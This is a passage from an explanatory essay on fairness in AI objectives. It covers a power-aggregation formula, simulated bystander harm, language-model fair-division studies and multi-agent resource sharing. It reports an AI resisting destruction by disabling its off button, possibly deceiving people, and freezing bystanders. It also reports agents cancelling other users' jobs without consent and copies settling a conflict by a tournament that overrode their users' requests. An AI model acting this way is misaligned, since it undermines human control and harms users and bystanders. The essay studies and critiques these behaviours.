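4. **The group's power over time.** This is L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵘ 2^(−ηPᵤ))^ρ], where Pᵤ is the group's power u steps from now, γ discounts later steps, and E averages over possible futures. The parameters η and ρ penalise swings in power and uncertainty about it.

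The AI then favours actions that lead to a higher L, without always choosing the highest, in case the measure has missed something important.

Suppose ξ is 1 and two people have powers of 4 and 1. This is like one person choosing among 16 goals they are certain to reach and the other choosing between 2. The sum in step 3 is 1/16 + 1/2, so P is 0.83. If each person instead has a power of 2, equivalent to four such goals, the sum is 1/4 + 1/4 and P is 1. The equal case ranks higher although it has less total power. This ranking depends on ξ, which can be any positive number.

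| ξ | P for powers of 4 and 1 | P for powers of 2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.98 | 3 |

The ranking changes when ξ is about 0.69. Step 4 works in a similar way. If η and ρ are 1 and there is no discounting, a P of 1 now and 1 later ranks above a P of 3 now and 0 later.

The formula in step 3 follows from a set of axioms. The axiom that favours the weak, familiar from the study of inequality, is that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one is an improvement, provided the giver doesn't end up the weaker of the two. It implies that (3, 2) is better than (4, 1). It doesn't settle whether (2, 2) is also better than (4, 1), because that change reduces total power by one unit. Heitzig and Potham show that this axiom could be replaced by another, under which some losses to one person are too large to be offset by any gain to an equally powerful person.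 For step 4, their axioms also allow a plain discounted sum, but Heitzig and Potham chose the version that penalises swings.

In 2025 Heitzig and Potham set ξ at 1 to protect a person's last choice. If someone has two options and loses one, no gain to one other person who also has two can make up for it. But gains to two such people can, if each ends up with more than four options. In general, the protection holds against gains to at most 2^ξ − 1 such people. Protecting one person's last choice against gains to a million others would take a ξ of about 20, so a value that looks very egalitarian when comparing two people offers little protection in a large population.

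Ramps on the buses raise Ada's power whether or not she wants to travel. Cora counts as having little power, however contented she is, because she can attain few goals on her income. The wine Ben cannot afford adds nothing to his sum, which counts only goals he can attain.

### What the formula would lead an AI to do

Heitzig and Potham work out the AI's behaviour in several toy models. If people choose somewhat unreliably, adding options eventually reduces the chance that they achieve their goal. When ζ is 2, the best number of options is about e^β − 1, where β measures how reliably a person picks the option that serves their goal. If β is also 2, the best number is about six.

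The AI would also ask people to confirm their orders. If a person gives the wrong order one time in ten and the discount is 1% per step, asking once raises the score for the intended goal from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking again lowers it slightly, because the person may now reject a correct order by mistake.

Other results are less reassuring. In most cases the AI would let people pause it but disable a button that destroyed it, since destruction would permanently end its help. Heitzig and Potham also expect, without a formal proof, that it might mislead people about one another if false beliefs helped them coordinate. They aren't sure that such behaviour is undesirable, as it would occur only when it increased people's power by the measure they use. That seems to trust the measure too much, because people who want to switch off an AI system have often concluded that it is wrong about what helps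 them.

There is little experimental evidence. In 2025 Heitzig and Potham trained a simulated robot in a small grid where a locked door separated a person from the rest of the space. In all five training runs the robot fetched the key, opened the door and moved out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. The grid held only one person, so the simulation couldn't test how the formula weighs one person's power against another's. Heitzig and Potham left tests of the 2026 version to a later paper.

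### Trivial goals and the goal list

Counting goals has the same weakness as counting options. Suppose the city can either put ramps on the buses, which would let Ada choose among four places instead of staying at home, or replace her single-colour lamp with one that has 16 colours. If the list of possible goals includes each place, each colour and every combination of the two, the ramps add 2 bits to her power and the lamp adds 4, so an AI that maximised her power would give her the lamp.

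Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list of goals can distort the result if it divides some goals more finely than others. They suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal instead. The same distortion can still arise, because a developer must decide how finely the AI's model of the world describes lamps and places. They also warn that an AI could come to rely on a convenient but inaccurate model or goal list.

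Weighting goals by importance would solve the problem with the lamp. London and Heidari's test relies on Nussbaum's list of basic capabilities, but Heitzig and Potham avoid such lists because they are difficult to compile and require an AI to understand what each item means. They suggest that an AI could start out not knowing people's goals and gradually give more weight to the ones people seem to have. This would make the AI more useful, but it would also bring back the problem of adaptation, because once Ada stopped going out, the AI would learn to give less weight to the places that ramps would let her reach.

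An AI that keeps the plain count would still usually do as people ask, though it may seem indifferent to what they want. If Ada can reliably send it to fetch either a book or a coat, she can attain either goal, so obeying her raises her power. But the AI would have a reason to delay obeying someone who chooses to reduce her own options, for example by giving away her savings or taking a vow she cannot break. Heitzig and Potham show that in their model it eventually obeys.

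A plain count also includes cruel goals. Torturing a neighbour counts as much as visiting one, and the AI would refuse to help with the torture only because of what the victim would lose. Heitzig and Potham think this loss would normally be enough to make it refuse. Sen's objection to welfarism still applies in a new form, since the AI's only reason to refuse is the torture's effect on the distribution of power.

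### Harm to bystanders

An assistant that serves one person can reduce what others are able to do. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested this in simulated five-by-five grids, each containing a user, a bystander, an assistant, and boxes that blocked the way. They generated 400 layouts and trained an assistant in each, either to maximise the user's empowerment or to pursue the user's apparent goal. They measured empowerment by mutual information, without taking the maximum.

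An assistant *disempowered* the bystander if the bystander ended up with less empowerment than it would have had with an assistant acting at random. The table shows how often this happened across the 100 layouts in each row.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's apparent goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
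| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The gap is largest in the bottom row. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant pursuing a goal froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The other assistant had learned to estimate the user's empowerment assuming that the bystander would move at random, so it had less to gain from freezing. In other layouts, an assistant stayed on the square the bystander was trying to reach, or narrowed a passage and stood in it.

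These percentages don't show how often real assistants would harm bystanders, because the layouts deliberately placed boxes around the user and disempowerment was measured against an assistant that moved boxes at random. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner and the assistant left the boxes where they were. This counted as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes have let the bystander out, even though the bystander was no worse off than with no assistant at all.

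Yang and colleagues then tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the two people's empowerment. An assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of the 110 new layouts they used. The new assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Users reached their goals significantly less often and bystanders significantly more often.

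Someone has to decide how much a user should give up for people who never asked for the assistant. Yang and colleagues weighted the user and the other person equally, but say that no weighting is obviously correct. Adding up empowerment would also rank power levels of 4 and 1 above 2 and 2, because the total is higher. Heitzig and Potham's formula would give more weight to the person with less power.

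### How language models divide goods

When several people want the same things, an AI system may have to decide how much each person gets. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave four language models ten problems from a 2007 questionnaire and compared the models' answers with people's. In one problem, three people are to share three items and 5 units of money, and they value the items as follows:

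| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Bill | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Carl | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Suppose Ann gets item 1, Bill gets item 2 and Carl gets item 3, which they value at 45, 40 and 45. The money can then make them equally satisfied or prevent envy, but not both. If it goes to Bill, everyone has 45, but Carl would rather have Ann's item, which he values at 50. If it goes to Carl, the division passes Dworkin's envy test, but the values are 45, 40 and 50.

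Of the people surveyed, 55% gave the money to Bill and 13% gave it to Carl. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave it to Bill in 8% of its answers and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2%. The other two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, never gave it to Bill. The result is some evidence that people care about equal satisfaction, though most of Yaari and Bar-Hillel's respondents didn't equalise satisfaction when the numbers described tastes.

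The models' answers may reflect their reasoning more than their values. Their explanations suggest that they often handed out items one at a time to whoever valued them highly. When GPT-4o could choose from a menu of divisions, it picked the perfectly equal one more than 60% of the time in each of five problems. All four models date from 2024, so newer ones may be better at finding equal divisions without a menu.

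*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) asked models to judge a share from the point of view of the person receiving it. Each model played one of four pirates dividing ten items of treasure and said whether its share was acceptable. Some of the shares met various definitions of fairness, such as being worth at least a quarter of the treasure. The researchers compared each model's answers with those of 150 people who had faced the same questions.

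| Shares judged acceptable | People | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing only their own items | 80% | 33% |
| Seeing everyone's items | 86% | 19% |

GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest model in the study, often rejected a share when it could see a bundle it would have preferred, as did other advanced models. When a swap would have benefited both sides, every model made it more than 80% of the time, while people made it less than half the time. But some people accepted swaps that helped someone else and left themselves worse off, which most of the models never did.

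An agent built on such a model could turn down a deal that its user would have accepted because it insisted on a division without envy. When items can't be split, such a division may not exist. Han and colleagues also found that the models they examined used different criteria depending on the question. When asked whether a share was acceptable, the models usually applied a standard of fairness. When asked whether they wanted to swap, they mostly answered according to their own gain. A developer can therefore choose a currency of advantage unintentionally through the wording of a question.

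### Equal shares of computing power

AI systems run on computing power, which is scarce. In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested "universal basic compute", in which everyone would get a share of a future AI model's computing power to use, sell or give away.

Equal, tradable slices would work much like Dworkin's clamshells and pass his envy test for the same reason. But people would still benefit unequally, as the Kenyan business owners did from the same AI adviser. Ada might also have to use part of her slice to find routes without steps, which Ben doesn't need to do.

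People who hold a budget jointly can also waste it. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared one AI agent serving a whole group with a separate agent for each person. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. The others involved a queue of changes to a computer program, a fully booked clinic that had to fit in urgent patients, and group orders for food or travel. The table gives results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, in teams whose agents could message each other.

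| | One shared agent | One agent each |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Program changes: share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

For group orders, the shared agent met one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

Many of the failures came from poor coordination, which the researchers could often fix. As teams sharing a computing budget grew, fewer agents did anything. When an extra agent directed the others and was told to put the most valuable jobs first, teams of four and eight outperformed the shared agent. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the teams' success to 95%. With group orders, an agent often paid before reading a message about the request. Blocking payment until it had read its messages fixed 73% of the failed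 Opus 5 runs, compared with 46% when the researchers only ran them again. The results are therefore stronger evidence against leaving agents to organise themselves than against giving each person their own agent.

Whether a result is "worse" also depends on what the researchers counted. For the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues gave each job a value based on its user's priorities and added up the values of the finished jobs. This total can rise even if one user gets nothing. Agents based on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, and runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. Like Bentham's sum, the score leaves out who did what to whom. The researchers noticed this problem and reported the interference separately, along with how evenly the results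 were spread across users.

Agents can also coordinate well with each other while failing their own users. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several copies of its Mythos 5 model that had conflicting instructions for the same program. They agreed to hold a tournament to see whose version performed best, and the copies that lost gave up what their users had asked for. A tournament may be a sensible way to settle a dispute, but the agents chose it themselves, and a user who cared about something other than performance had no say.
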